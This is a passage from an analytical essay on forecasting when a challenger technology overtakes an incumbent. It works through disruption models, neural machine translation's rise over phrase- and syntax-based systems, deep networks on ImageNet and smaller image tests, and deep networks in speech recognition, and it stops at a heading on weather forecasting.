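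The researchers' own "Step And Wait" model, which predicts the size of the next jump and the time until it happens, had the best median result, 0.13. But it came first or tied for first for only 10 of the 25 technologies.

Five years is a short test for technologies that can go much longer without improving. The average wait between improvements was about 14 years for gas-discharge lamps and 20 for incandescent bulbs, so predicting no change over five years was safe. That prediction would be a bad one over several decades, and it can't be used to estimate when a challenger that is behind will overtake. The result is therefore a reason to distrust a trend line's prediction for the next few years, particularly when the record contains only one or two jumps. It is much weaker evidence about whether a slope estimated from many jumps is useful over a longer period.

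### The rivals' rates of improvement

Sood and Tellis also built a statistical model that estimates a technology's *hazard*, the chance that it will cause disruption in a given year if it hasn't already done so. The inputs include the time since the technology entered, whether it was cheaper than the dominant one at entry, whether a newcomer to the market introduced it, and how much its performance had improved over the previous year. Technologies that had recently improved or had a low price tended to have a higher hazard of technology disruption.

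As a check, they added the dominant technology's rate of improvement and the difference between the two rivals' rates, which is in effect a closing rate measured over one year. They report that this did not materially change the results.

There are reasons not to treat this as evidence against a method that divides the gap by the closing rate. Sood and Tellis say only that their results held up, not whether the added difference itself had an effect. The model also already included the challenger's own improvement. If the dominant technology doesn't improve in most years, subtracting its improvement from the challenger's usually changes nothing, so the new variable adds little information.

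More importantly, the model has no variable for the size of the gap, and the closing rate alone is little help in predicting when a challenger will catch up. The change over a single year is also a very noisy estimate of the long-run slope when technologies improve in jumps.

The check suggests that the difference between the rivals' improvement in a single year adds little warning beyond the challenger's own recent progress. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a headline that a challenger improved twice as fast as the incumbent last year. The model was not built to test whether the size of the gap and the long-run rate at which it closes together predict when the challenger will overtake.

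### Predicting one technology from the other 35

To test the model's predictions, Sood and Tellis left out each technology in turn, estimated the model from the other 35, and applied it to the one left out. They predicted disruption in the first year when the estimated probability that it had not yet happened fell below a cut-off. They made one set of predictions using only information from when the technology entered the market, and another that they updated every year.

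| Technology disruption | At entry | Updated yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions correctly predicted | 75% | 55% |
| Non-disruptions correctly predicted | 63% | 85% |
| Average error in the year | 3.6 years | 6.1 years |

The percentages at entry correspond to correct predictions for 15 of the 20 technologies that overtook and 10 of the 16 that didn't, or 25 of the 36 overall. Predicting disruption for every technology would have been right 20 times, so the model is a modest improvement.

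The updated forecasts had the larger error in years, which is surprising because they used more recent information. Sood and Tellis attribute this to two false positives, impact printers and incandescent lighting, for which the model predicted disruptions that never happened. Each was the first technology in its market and had a long life, so the model had many years in which to produce a false positive. Sood and Tellis don't explain how they assigned an error in years to an event that never happened. They defend the errors as reasonable for rare events in histories that span decades, and in the published abstract they describe the model's out-of-sample accuracy as good.

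The test was easier than real forecasting in two respects. Sood and Tellis chose the cut-off to balance the two kinds of mistake, which requires knowing the outcomes. They also left out one technology at a time, so the model's prediction for arc-discharge lamps, introduced in 1908, draws on the later histories of laser printers and liquid-crystal displays. A hindcast would use only what was known in 1908. The errors of 3.6 and 6.1 years are therefore best treated as a benchmark for a different and better-informed method, not as estimates of how far off a pair of extended trend lines would be.

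### Choosing the challenger afterwards

If a forecaster had drawn a rising trend line for each of the 17 technologies that entered behind and predicted that it would overtake, about 6 of those predictions would have come true. Testing the method later only on challengers remembered as winners would leave out the other 11, and the method would appear to be right every time. This hindsight selection can make extrapolation look almost infallible even when all the data are accurate. It also makes the predicted dates look better, because it removes the stalled challengers, for which the extrapolation was most wrong.

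Choosing the challenger is often difficult without hindsight. Computer memory had nine technologies over its history, including punched cards, vacuum tubes, magnetic disks and holographic storage. In a later summary for managers, also titled *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2014) acknowledge that it was not always easy to predict which technology would prevail, because old and new ones coexisted and progress was erratic.

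General Motors spent over a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells for cars, according to Sood and colleagues, but lithium-ion batteries improved faster in the 2000s. Tesla had a lithium-ion car on the market in 2006, and General Motors followed in December 2010. Sood and colleagues suggest that managers might have foreseen the improvement in lithium-ion batteries by using the Step And Wait model, but this seems convincing mainly because the reader already knows which battery to look at. The growth rates they calculate from the model are 0.19 a year for fuel cells and 0.06 for galvanic cells, the broader category that would include lithium-ion batteries. A manager who compared those rates would have had a reason to back fuel cells, as General Motors did.

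A fair hindcast has to include all the challengers a forecaster could have named on the cut-off date, even those that later stalled. The forecaster extends each one's trend line and counts every predicted crossing that didn't happen as an error. This is especially important for learned methods in computing, where the best-known contests, such as those in Go and image recognition, are famous partly because the challenger won.

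## Machine translation, 2013 to 2016: one early result for the challenger

Machine translation is another field in which a new method overtook the established ones. On one English-to-German test, translation by neural networks was behind the established methods in 2015 and well ahead a year later. The case is well suited to trend lines because all the methods were scored on the same text over several years.

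There were two established methods. *Phrase-based* translation cuts a sentence into short runs of words, looks up translations of each collected from a large body of human-translated text, and picks the combination with the best total score. *Syntax-based* translation works similarly but uses rules that follow grammatical structure, which helps when a German verb has to move to the end of a clause. Both learn their phrases and rules from data, but researchers improved them largely by designing new features for the scoring formula, so both are partly engineered and partly learned. The challenger, *neural* translation, trains a single neural network to read a sentence and write its translation one word at a time.

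The metric is BLEU, which scores a system's output from 0 to 100 based on the words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. BLEU is automatic and takes little effort to compute, but it gives a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the human one, and scores on different texts or language pairs aren't comparable.

Most of the results come from WMT, an annual conference where teams translate the same news articles. The articles change each year, so scores from different years don't form a trend. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2016), a set of slides, avoids this by showing four years of results on the 2013 articles. These results are all from the University of Edinburgh, where Rico Sennrich worked, except the first neural score, which is from the University of Montréal. The 2017 score is from his later slides, also titled *Neural Machine Translation*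 (Sennrich, 2018).

| BLEU, English to German | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | – |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | – |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

### The forecast at the end of 2015

By 2015, syntax-based translation was the stronger incumbent. A least-squares line through its first three scores rises by 1.3 points a year, from 21.8 in 2015 to a predicted 23.1 in 2016. Neural translation's only score was 2.9 points below the line, and a single score is not enough to project a crossing date.

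The forecaster could still have asked how fast neural translation would need to improve. To meet the syntax-based line in 2016, it had to gain about 4.2 points in a year. Over two years, syntax-based translation had gained 2.6 points and phrase-based translation 0.5. Neural translation actually gained 5.8 points in the year to 2016. If the forecaster had guessed 2 points a year, the lines would have met in 2019, and at 1.3 points a year they would never have met. The forecaster had no basis in the series for choosing one guess over another.

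In 2016, a forecaster could for the first time draw a line through two neural scores. Extending it to 2017 would have given a score of 30.5, but the actual score was 26.0. The forecaster would have correctly predicted that neural translation would stay ahead, but the line's slope was more than four times too steep.

Syntax-based translation, the incumbent, also departed from its trend line, scoring 22.1 in 2016, a full point below the forecast. Neural translation therefore needed to gain only 3.2 points to catch up. The incumbent's slope was estimated from only three scores, so its 95% interval is wide, from −2.4 to 5.0 points a year.

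Part of that slope may have come from neural components, the challenger's own technique. In *Machine Translation*, a talk from June 2015, Koehn (2015) reports that Edinburgh's syntax-based system scored 22.6 without neural components and 24.0 with them on that year's test. Koehn warns that the two versions also differed in other ways. But if the neural components added the same 1.4 points on the 2013 articles, the purely statistical score for 2015 would have been 20.6 instead of 22.0. The line would then have reached 21.3 in 2016, and neural translation would have needed 2.4 points instead of 4.2 to meet it.

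The table also shows a smaller crossing between the two incumbents, phrase-based and syntax-based translation. At the end of 2014, phrase-based translation led by 0.7 points. It had gained 0.6 points over the past year, while syntax-based translation had gained 0.8. With two scores for each method, a forecaster could have divided the gap by the closing rate of 0.2 points a year and predicted a crossing in three and a half years. But syntax-based translation was already 1.2 points ahead by the next year.

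The series might be unusable in a strict hindcast. Sennrich presented it in September 2016, and his source for the 2015 neural score is the website of a 2016 conference tutorial. A forecaster in December 2015 may never have seen these scores together. But that forecaster would have had other neural results, some of which showed neural translation already ahead.

### Subword units and back-translated text

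Two techniques contributed much of the jump. Each removed a specific handicap.

The early networks could handle only a limited vocabulary. Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the 50,000 most frequent German words covered only 90.4 percent of the words in a test set. German forms long compounds freely, so many of its words are rare. A network would write an "unknown word" marker in place of a word outside its vocabulary, and another program could then try to replace the marker using a dictionary.

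Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch solved this with *subword units*. Their procedure starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words end up whole, while rare ones remain in pieces that the network can combine. In one of Sennrich's examples, an earlier network translated "indoor temperature" as "Innenpool" (indoor pool), and the subword network correctly built "Innentemperatur" from two parts. The effect on BLEU was fairly small, with Sennrich's 2018 slides showing an English-to-German score rising from 22.0 to 22.8, still below the 24.4 of a statistical system.

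*Back-translation* had a larger effect. Phrase-based systems had long used ordinary German text, which is far more plentiful than translated text, to judge whether their output sounded like German. Neural systems trained mostly on translated sentence pairs. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, found a simple way to use the rest:

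1. Train a network to translate from German to English.
2. Use it to translate ordinary German sentences into English.
3. Pair each machine-made English sentence with the genuine German one.
4. Add these pairs to the human-translated ones and train the English-to-German network on both.

The English side contains errors, but the network is learning to write the German side, which is real text. The team added 3.6 million such pairs to 4.2 million human-translated ones, and making them took about a week on one graphics processor. On the 2015 test the score rose from 23.6 to 26.5, compared with 24.4 for the syntax-based system. (These figures are from the paper's June 2016 revision. It first appeared in November 2015.)

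*Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports a score of 22.4 on the 2015 test for a network that already used subword units. Back-translation raised the score to 25.8. An *ensemble*, which averaged the predictions of four saved versions of the network, raised it to 27.5, and rescoring the best candidates with networks that wrote the sentence from right to left raised it to 28.1. Back-translation accounted for 3.4 points of the 5.7-point gain.

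Adding more text made back-translation more useful. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) reports a score of 35 on WMT's 2014 English-to-German test using 226 million ordinary German sentences. Sennrich and colleagues' ensemble had scored 25.0 on that test, although network designs had also improved in between. A forecaster at the end of 2015 could not have calculated a yearly rate of improvement for a technique that was at most a few weeks old, but reading the 2015 back-translation paper closely would have given them a better reason to expect a jump than looking only at the trend lines.

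### Looking for a slope in other results

Neural translation had more than one result by the end of 2015, just not on the 2013 articles. The obvious remedy for the missing slope is to borrow one from other language pairs. Koehn's talk lists the University of Montréal's neural scores in five directions at WMT 2015, beside the best statistical system in each:

| Direction | Best statistical | Neural | Neural lead |
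|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 29.3 | 27.9 | −1.4 |
| English to German | 24.0 | 22.4 | −1.6 |
| Czech to English | 26.2 | 23.8 | −2.4 |
| English to Czech | 18.2 | 18.4 | +0.2 |
| Finnish to English | 19.7 | 13.6 | −6.1 |

These results all come from the same round, so they give five gaps but don't show how any of them changed over time. The gaps also vary too widely to combine into a trend. Jean and colleagues had already reported 37.19 for neural translation on English to French, against 37.03 for the best phrase-based system. A forecaster who plotted that small lead and the later Finnish result together would have concluded that neural translation was falling behind.

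Comparing several papers on English to French translation doesn't help much either. The single-network scores that Jean and colleagues list rose from 30.6 to 34.6, but the papers appeared so close together that the yearly rate would be implausibly high. Combining eight networks added another 2.6 points, but a team can do that only once before the gains shrink.

The best substitute is English to German itself, on WMT's 2014 test. Jean and colleagues scored 21.6 on it in a paper they posted in December 2014 and revised in March 2015. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) scored 23.0 in August, in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. Both teams used ensembles of eight networks. A gain of 1.4 points in five to eight months is 2.1 to 3.4 points a year. With that slope and the gap on the 2013 articles, the forecast crossing is 1.4 to 3.6 years after the 2015 round, but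 neural translation was ahead within one year.

The borrowed slope would therefore have been useful, though it was too gentle. It correctly suggested that neural translation was improving faster than its rivals and would overtake them within a few years. But it was based on only two results, from different laboratories.

This forecast would hardly have been needed, however, because neural translation was already ahead on the test that supplied the slope. The winning phrase-based system at WMT 2014 scored 20.7, below both neural ensembles. On the 2015 test, Montréal's ensemble scored 24.9 and the syntax-based system 24.0. A conventional language model reranked the Montréal ensemble's output, but Luong and colleagues reached 25.9 soon afterwards without one. In the opposite direction, German to English, their best score was 24.9, below the 29.2 scored by Edinburgh's phrase-based system.

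The evidence on English to German may conflict because the sources differ on whether an ensemble of networks counts as a neural system. In Koehn's table, Montréal's ensemble beat its single network by 2.5 points, almost as much as the 2.9-point gap on the 2013 articles. Sennrich doesn't say whether the 18.9 on his chart is from a single network or an ensemble. If it is from a single network, neural translation was already closer than the chart shows.

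### An earlier win on recorded talks

A neural system by Luong and Christopher Manning won the English-to-German task for TED talks in the 2015 evaluation at IWSLT, a workshop on translating spoken language. Sennrich's 2016 slides summarize an analysis by Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues, who measured how much people had to change each system's output to correct it. Excluding changes in word order, the error rate was 21.7 percent for the neural system and 28.3 percent for a phrase-based one. The rate of word-order errors was 1.5 percent for the neural system and 3.5 percent for the phrase-based one.

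This decisive lead came in the same year as the 18.9 on the news articles. The texts and the way of measuring errors were different, and the neural system was an ensemble of eight. Any of these could explain some of the disagreement. A forecaster using the results on the talks would have concluded at the end of 2015 that the crossing had already happened.

Later results also depended on the kind of text. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems of both types on five kinds of text. When tested on the kind of text they were trained on, the neural systems did better on computer manuals and film subtitles, while the phrase-based systems did better on law, medicine and the Koran. The neural systems held up much less well on other kinds of text. After training on medical text, for instance, the neural system scored 3.9 on legal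 text and the phrase-based one 10.2. Some of the neural output was fluent but unrelated to the original, which is worse for a reader than an obvious failure.

### BLEU and the human judges

WMT also asks people to compare translations, because its organizers consider automatic scores useful only if they agree with human judgement. In 2016, 150 annotators spent 939 hours ranking translations of the same sentences. WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016) reports that Edinburgh's neural systems won outright in four of their eight translation directions and tied for first place in three.

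The exception was English to Russian, where the judges ranked PROMT's rule-based system first by a wide margin. A rule-based system translates with dictionaries and grammar rules that people write, so it is a much more engineered method than the statistical incumbents. PROMT's system scored 22.3 on BLEU, ninth among the twelve systems on Sennrich's slide, while Edinburgh's neural system scored 26.0. Neural translation had comfortably overtaken the rule-based system on BLEU, but not yet in human preference.

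English to German shows the same mismatch. PROMT's rule-based system scored 23.4 BLEU and Edinburgh's phrase-based system 28.4, but the judges preferred the rule-based one. This is probably because systems trained on large collections of human translations tend to choose the same wording as the human reference, which raises their BLEU scores. A rule-based system may choose a correct but less usual wording and get no credit for it. BLEU is therefore especially risky for comparing an engineered method with a learned one, because it biases the gap between their scores, and more data will not remove that bias.

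The date when one statistical method overtook the other also depends on the metric. Koehn reports that people preferred Edinburgh's syntax-based English-to-German translations to its phrase-based ones 55 percent of the time in both 2013 and 2014. On the 2013 articles, however, syntax-based translation scored lower on BLEU in both of those years and higher only in 2015. The crossing therefore came at least two years earlier by human preference than by BLEU.

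Even human ratings depend on what the raters are asked. WMT also had people rate separately whether a translation was good English and whether it preserved the meaning. Sennrich's 2018 slides compare Edinburgh's neural system with an anonymous online service in four directions into English. The neural system's average rating was 13 percent higher for fluency but only 1 percent higher for meaning, and on Romanian and Russian it scored lower than the online service for meaning. In 2016, someone who wanted to read foreign news comfortably therefore had a clear reason to switch to the neural system, while someone who needed accurate content had much less reason to.

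### Crossing by amount of training text

Koehn and Knowles plotted English-to-Spanish translation scores against the amount of translated text the systems learned from. They trained both types of system on 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations, then on half of that text, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1,024, or about 0.4 million words.

| Training text (English words) | Phrase-based | Neural |
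|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The lines cross at about 15 million words. Over the six doublings from the smallest collection to 24.1 million words, the neural score rose by an average of 4.0 points per doubling and the phrase-based score by 1.4. Over the remaining four doublings, the average gains were 1.4 and 0.9 points. The neural line is therefore far from straight even on a logarithmic scale, and its steepest part ends near the crossing.

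The crossing comes at a larger amount of training data if the phrase-based system gets extra text to learn from. Koehn and Knowles also gave it a language model trained on 2 billion words of ordinary text, which raised its score on the full collection to 30.4. Neural translation still scored higher, at 31.1, but it needed far more than 15 million words to pull ahead. This is probably why Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, describe the same experiment as showing that neural translation wins only above 100 million words.

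Sennrich and Zhang suspected that the real problem was the settings. Researchers had chosen them for large collections and then used them unchanged on small ones. They tested this on German-to-English TED talks, with collections of between 100,000 and 3.2 million words. With the usual settings, the neural system scored 0.0 on the smallest collection, while the phrase-based system scored 15.9. They then improved the neural system step by step:

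| Change to the neural system, 100,000 words | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Usual settings | 0.0 |
| Newer network design and standard training improvements | 7.2 |
| Smaller vocabulary of subword units | 12.1 |
| Smaller batches of training examples | 12.4 |
| Hiding more words and connections at random during training | 15.9 |
| Other tuning | 16.6 |

The tuned system beat phrase-based translation at every data size tested. Its lead was 0.7 points at 100,000 words and 6.2 at 3.2 million. It also won on Korean to English, by 10.4 to 6.6. The experiments used different languages and texts from Koehn and Knowles's, so the two crossing points aren't directly comparable. But with the older settings, the neural system still lost at 3.2 million words, as the 2017 results would suggest, so the different languages and texts are unlikely to explain the reversal.

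In two years, the estimated crossing fell from about 15 million words to below 100,000, a reduction of at least 150-fold. If someone in 2017 had used the curves to forecast when neural translation would become the better choice for a language with a million words of translated text, they would have concluded that the collection first had to grow fifteenfold. For a small language, that could take decades. With better network settings, neural translation became the better choice without any more text.

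## Image and speech recognition: early results only on other tests

Neural translation had one early score on the test where it later overtook its rivals. Forecasters had even less data for image recognition. On ImageNet, the field's main contest, no deep neural network was near the lead before 2012, when one won by almost ten points. Similarly, in speech recognition, deep networks were already well ahead of the usual method in their first published result on the Switchboard telephone calls. In both fields, though, similar networks had done well on smaller tests, so a forecaster might have tried to draw a trend line from those results.

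### ImageNet, 2010 to 2012

The contest gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested its program on new ones. The program could make five guesses per photograph, and only a photograph with five wrong guesses counted as an error. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Olga Russakovsky and her fellow organisers, gives each team's best error rate:

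| Year | Winner | Error (%) | Runner-up | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2 | Xerox | 33.6 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8 | University of Amsterdam | 31.0 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4 | University of Tokyo and partner | 26.2 |

The winners in 2010 and 2011 and the runner-up in 2012 all used hand-designed features, such as SIFT, which describes a small patch of a photograph by the directions of the edges in it. The teams then fitted a fairly simple classifier to the labelled examples. The Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton instead trained a deep *convolutional network*, now usually called AlexNet, directly on the pixels. Such a network has many layers of small filters that slide across the whole image, and training sets the filters as well as the final classifier. With extra training photographs, AlexNet's error fell to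 15.3 percent.

At the end of 2011, a forecaster had two winning scores for the engineered methods. The line through them falls by 2.4 points a year and predicts 23.4 percent for 2012. One team, Xerox, had improved by 7.8 points in a year with the same general approach, and repeating that would have taken it to 18.0 percent. The best engineered entry in 2012 actually scored 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the year before. Xerox, now with a French partner, scored 27.1 percent, which may mean that the 2012 test was a little harder.

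The official results from ImageNet (2012) suggest that recombining the old features could bring little further improvement. The Tokyo team's listed entries combined the scores from several hand-designed features in different ways, and all had error rates between 26.2 and 27.0 percent.

The deep network had no earlier score on this test, so the forecaster could not calculate a gap, a closing rate or a crossing date. Its first score, 16.4 percent, was far ahead of the old trend. If engineered methods had kept improving by 2.4 points a year from their 2011 result, they would have reached that score at about the time of the 2015 contest, or roughly a year later if the line is drawn on a logarithmic scale.

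Most researchers switched to the new method, so work on the older ones did not continue at full strength. Russakovsky and her colleagues report that the vast majority of entries to the 2013 image contest used deep convolutional networks. The contest attracted 24 teams that year, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. Developers now mostly compare general-purpose models on broader tasks, such as answering questions about photographs, documents and recordings, instead of using the image and speech tests in these cases.

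### Digits, road signs and small photographs

Deep networks had a much longer record on simpler images. In February 2012, months before that year's ImageNet results, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported record scores on several tests. The method trains several convolutional networks separately, often on differently prepared versions of the same images, and averages their outputs.

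| Test | Deep networks, error (%) | Best earlier or rival result (%) | Method behind that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (NIST) | 0.77 | 1.88 | Support vector machine |
| Chinese characters | 6.5 | 10.01 | Hand-designed features |
| Traffic signs | 0.54 | 1.69 | Another convolutional network |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 11.21 | 18.50 | Sparse coding |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds (NORB) | 3.57 | 5.00 | Sparse coding |

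A support vector machine is a standard classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between categories. Sparse coding describes each patch of an image as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary. Researchers usually fit the dictionary to data, so sparse coding is partly a learned method, though a much shallower one than a deep network. The runner-up on traffic signs was also a convolutional network, by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun, so the table doesn't show how far behind the engineered methods were.

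The longest series for neural networks comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Cireşan and colleagues list earlier error rates of 0.40 percent from 2003, 0.39 from 2006, 0.35 from 2010 and 0.27 from 2011, and their own is 0.23. All of these results are from neural networks, so a forecaster could have drawn their trend line, but they apparently had no engineered method left to catch on this test. The improvement from 0.27 to 0.23 percent also amounts to only four fewer mistakes in 10,000 digits.

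The error rate on MNIST fell by about an eighth in the seven years to 2010, then by almost a quarter in the following year. Cireşan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in deep networks to graphics processors, which they say can run carefully written training code 50 to 100 times faster than an ordinary processor. With graphics processors, training on the Chinese characters took a few days instead of more than a year.

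That test had about 939,000 training images and 3,755 categories, so it was comparable to ImageNet in size. A forecaster could therefore have known by early 2012 that training a deep network on about a million images was practical. But the images were much easier to classify than ImageNet's. Each was a single character, centred and resized to 40 by 40 pixels, while an ImageNet photograph might show a dog anywhere in a cluttered kitchen.

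### Joining results from different tests

These scores are all error rates in percent, but they don't belong on one chart because the same percentage means different things on different tests. Random guessing gives a 90 percent error rate with ten categories and one guess, and 99.5 percent with ImageNet's thousand categories and five guesses. The images also differ in difficulty. Someone who drew a line from the 0.27 percent on digits in 2011 to the 11.21 percent on small photographs in 2012 would wrongly conclude that deep networks had become about forty times worse.

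To convert scores on one test roughly into scores on another, a forecaster needs several systems with scores on both. Cireşan and colleagues' networks had no ImageNet scores, and their comparisons didn't include the ImageNet winners. Even if some systems had scores on both tests, a conversion based on engineered systems might not hold for deep networks. In translation, the amount of training text determined which method was ahead, and image tests also differ in size.

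A rougher approach is to divide the deep network's error by its best rival's on each test and assume that the ratio will be about the same on ImageNet. A ratio below 1 means that the network is ahead. In February 2012, the ratios were 0.65 for Chinese characters and 0.61 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying the 2011 ImageNet winner's error of 25.8 percent by these ratios gives forecasts of 16.8 and 15.6 percent for the first deep-network entry, whose actual error was 16.4 percent.

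A forecast this accurate must be partly luck. The same method gives an ImageNet error of 10.6 percent from the digits and 18.4 percent from the NORB toys. A bigger problem is that the forecast depends on the month in which it is made. At the end of 2011, the best convolutional networks that Cireşan and colleagues cite had higher error rates than sparse coding on both CIFAR-10 (19.51 percent against 18.50) and NORB (5.60 against 5.00). Those ratios predict ImageNet errors of 27.2 and 28.9 percent, which would have lost to the 2011 winner. Within about two months, the forecast went from slightly behind that winner to nearly ten points ahead of it.

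The order in which neural networks overtook other methods is more reliable than any of these numbers. They led on digits for years before they led on photographs, and they took the CIFAR-10 record before winning ImageNet. This fits the explanation that computing power was limiting them, since the simplest images need the smallest networks. But the intervals were very uneven. The oldest MNIST result on the list came nine years before the ImageNet win, the traffic-sign contest about one year before, and the CIFAR-10 record well under a year before. A forecaster who knew only that neural networks led on digits could not have told whether they would take two years or twenty to lead on photographs.

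### From TIMIT to telephone calls

Speech recognition gives a cleaner sequence of results because related teams applied much the same method first to small tests and then to large ones. The standard recognizer combined two statistical models. A *hidden Markov model* represented the order of sounds, and *Gaussian mixtures* (weighted sums of bell-shaped curves) estimated how well each short slice of audio matched each sound. Developers converted recordings into hand-designed features, then fitted both models to those features. The new method replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network and kept the hidden Markov model.

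The small test was TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences in which a program must identify the individual speech sounds, or phones. Its standard test set has only 24 speakers. *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, 2009) reported an error rate of 23.0 percent for a deep network, compared with 27.3 percent for a standard Gaussian-mixture system and 24.4 percent for the best earlier result with any method. *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues, 2010) reported 20.5 percent.

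The 2009 lead was partly due to comparison with a weak version of the established method. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that another team achieved a similar improvement on TIMIT at about the same time, using techniques that developers of large recognizers already had. A Gaussian-mixture system trained with such techniques had an error rate of 21.7 percent, which was 1.3 points better than the 2009 network and 1.2 points worse than the 2010 network. Small tests are prone to this problem because the people who build the best versions of the established method may not enter them. When they don't, the new method overtakes a version of the established one that nobody would use in a real product.

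The next test was harder and used spoken searches from mobile phones. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) trained a deep network on data from Microsoft's Bing voice search, and it got 16.0 percent fewer sentences wrong than a strong Gaussian-mixture system. The recordings included noise, accents and hesitations, but the training set was still only 24 hours of speech.

In the same year, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported results for the method on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The word error rate was 18.5 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for Gaussian mixtures, a relative reduction of about a third. This came about two years after the first TIMIT result.

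Hinton and colleagues say that the team applied the voice-search training recipe to Switchboard unaltered, so we can test how well the voice-search result would have predicted the Switchboard one. A forecaster could have assumed the same 16 percent cut and predicted an error rate of 23.0 percent on Switchboard. That forecast would have been right that the deep network would win, but it would have predicted only about half of the improvement.

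Results on other large tests don't reveal a simple rule for how big the improvement should be:

| Test | Hours of training speech for the deep network | Gaussian mixtures, error (%) | Deep network, error (%) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7% |
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 33% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |
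| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 23% |

The Bing figures are sentence error rates, and the others are word error rates. On Google Voice Input, the Gaussian system had the advantage of more training speech. Deep networks had lower error rates on all five tests, but the size of the improvement has no clear relation to the amount of training speech. A forecaster could not have used the TIMIT result to predict which tests would show a large gain.

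The size of the Switchboard win also depends on which older system the deep network is compared with. Gaussian mixtures reached an error rate of 18.6 percent with 2,000 hours of training speech, adjustment to each speaker and several passes over each recording. On a chart of the best scores to date, the deep network would therefore lead by only 0.1 percentage points. It used less than a sixth of the training speech and a single pass, which is more impressive but would not appear on the chart.

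### Wins on small tests that did not scale

The speech results are the best case for treating a win on a small test as an early signal. A forecaster who took the TIMIT result seriously would have had about two years' notice of a major change in the field. But this example was chosen with the knowledge that the new method later succeeded. A fairer check would take all the methods that won on small tests and count how many went on to succeed.

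Mohamed and colleagues provide a rough way to do this, because they list earlier results on the same TIMIT test set. Five of the earlier methods had a lower error rate than the standard system's 27.3 percent:

- augmented conditional random fields (26.6)
- recurrent neural networks (26.1)
- a Bayesian version of the Gaussian-mixture system (25.6)
- hidden trajectory models (24.8)
- a combination of different classifiers (24.4)

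None of them had replaced ordinary Gaussian mixtures in large recognizers by 2012, when Hinton and colleagues wrote that most current systems still used these mixtures. A forecaster who took every win over the standard system as a signal would have had five false alarms and one correct call. That count overstates the false alarms, since some of the five were improvements to the standard system more than challengers to it. It is still consistent with Hinton and colleagues' warning that gains on TIMIT do not necessarily carry over to large vocabularies, less controlled recordings and much more training data.

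Recurrent networks are the clearest case. They read audio in sequence and carry information forward from one slice to the next, which should suit speech. But Graves, Jaitly and Mohamed (2013) wrote in *Hybrid Speech Recognition with Deep Bidirectional LSTM* that researchers had been considering recurrent networks for almost twenty years, and that they had still not become a staple of large-vocabulary speech recognition.

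Graves and colleagues then found the same difficulty with a newer design, a recurrent network. On TIMIT, its error rate of 18.0 percent equalled the best known result and was substantially lower than that of the best ordinary deep networks. On a 14-hour set of read *Wall Street Journal* text, its word error rate was 11.7 percent, compared with 12.3 for an ordinary deep network and 13.1 for a Gaussian-mixture system. The ordinary network had not had the preliminary training that usually helped, so the recurrent network's true advantage may have been even smaller.

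They suggest that the network learned something about which words tend to follow each other, and that this interfered with the recognizer's separate language model. The conflict hardly matters on TIMIT, where the language model is weak, but it matters more on newspaper text, where the language model is strong and recognition relies heavily on it. If this is right, the small test left out the part of the problem that limited the method on the larger one.

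Recurrent networks became part of record-setting Switchboard systems within a few years. The early TIMIT win was therefore a correct sign of the method's potential, but anyone who had used it to predict a date would have been wrong by a decade or more.

At the end of 2011, sparse coding held the records on two image recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and NORB, with convolutional networks just behind. A forecaster using those tests to choose which challenger to plot for ImageNet would have picked sparse coding, but a deep convolutional network won ImageNet.

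Unlike the other TIMIT winners, the deep speech networks won again on voice search, which had harder recordings and a strong Gaussian system to beat. By then, it was also known that doubling the labelled training speech to 48 hours raised the share of correct sentences from 69.6 to 71.7 percent. These are better reasons to expect a win on a large test than the TIMIT score alone, but they came much later. A forecaster who waited for the voice-search result would have lost most of the two years' notice. Even then, the date of the Switchboard crossing depended on when somebody ran the experiment, because the network was already ahead when its first Switchboard score was published.

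## Weather forecasting: the best-measured crossing

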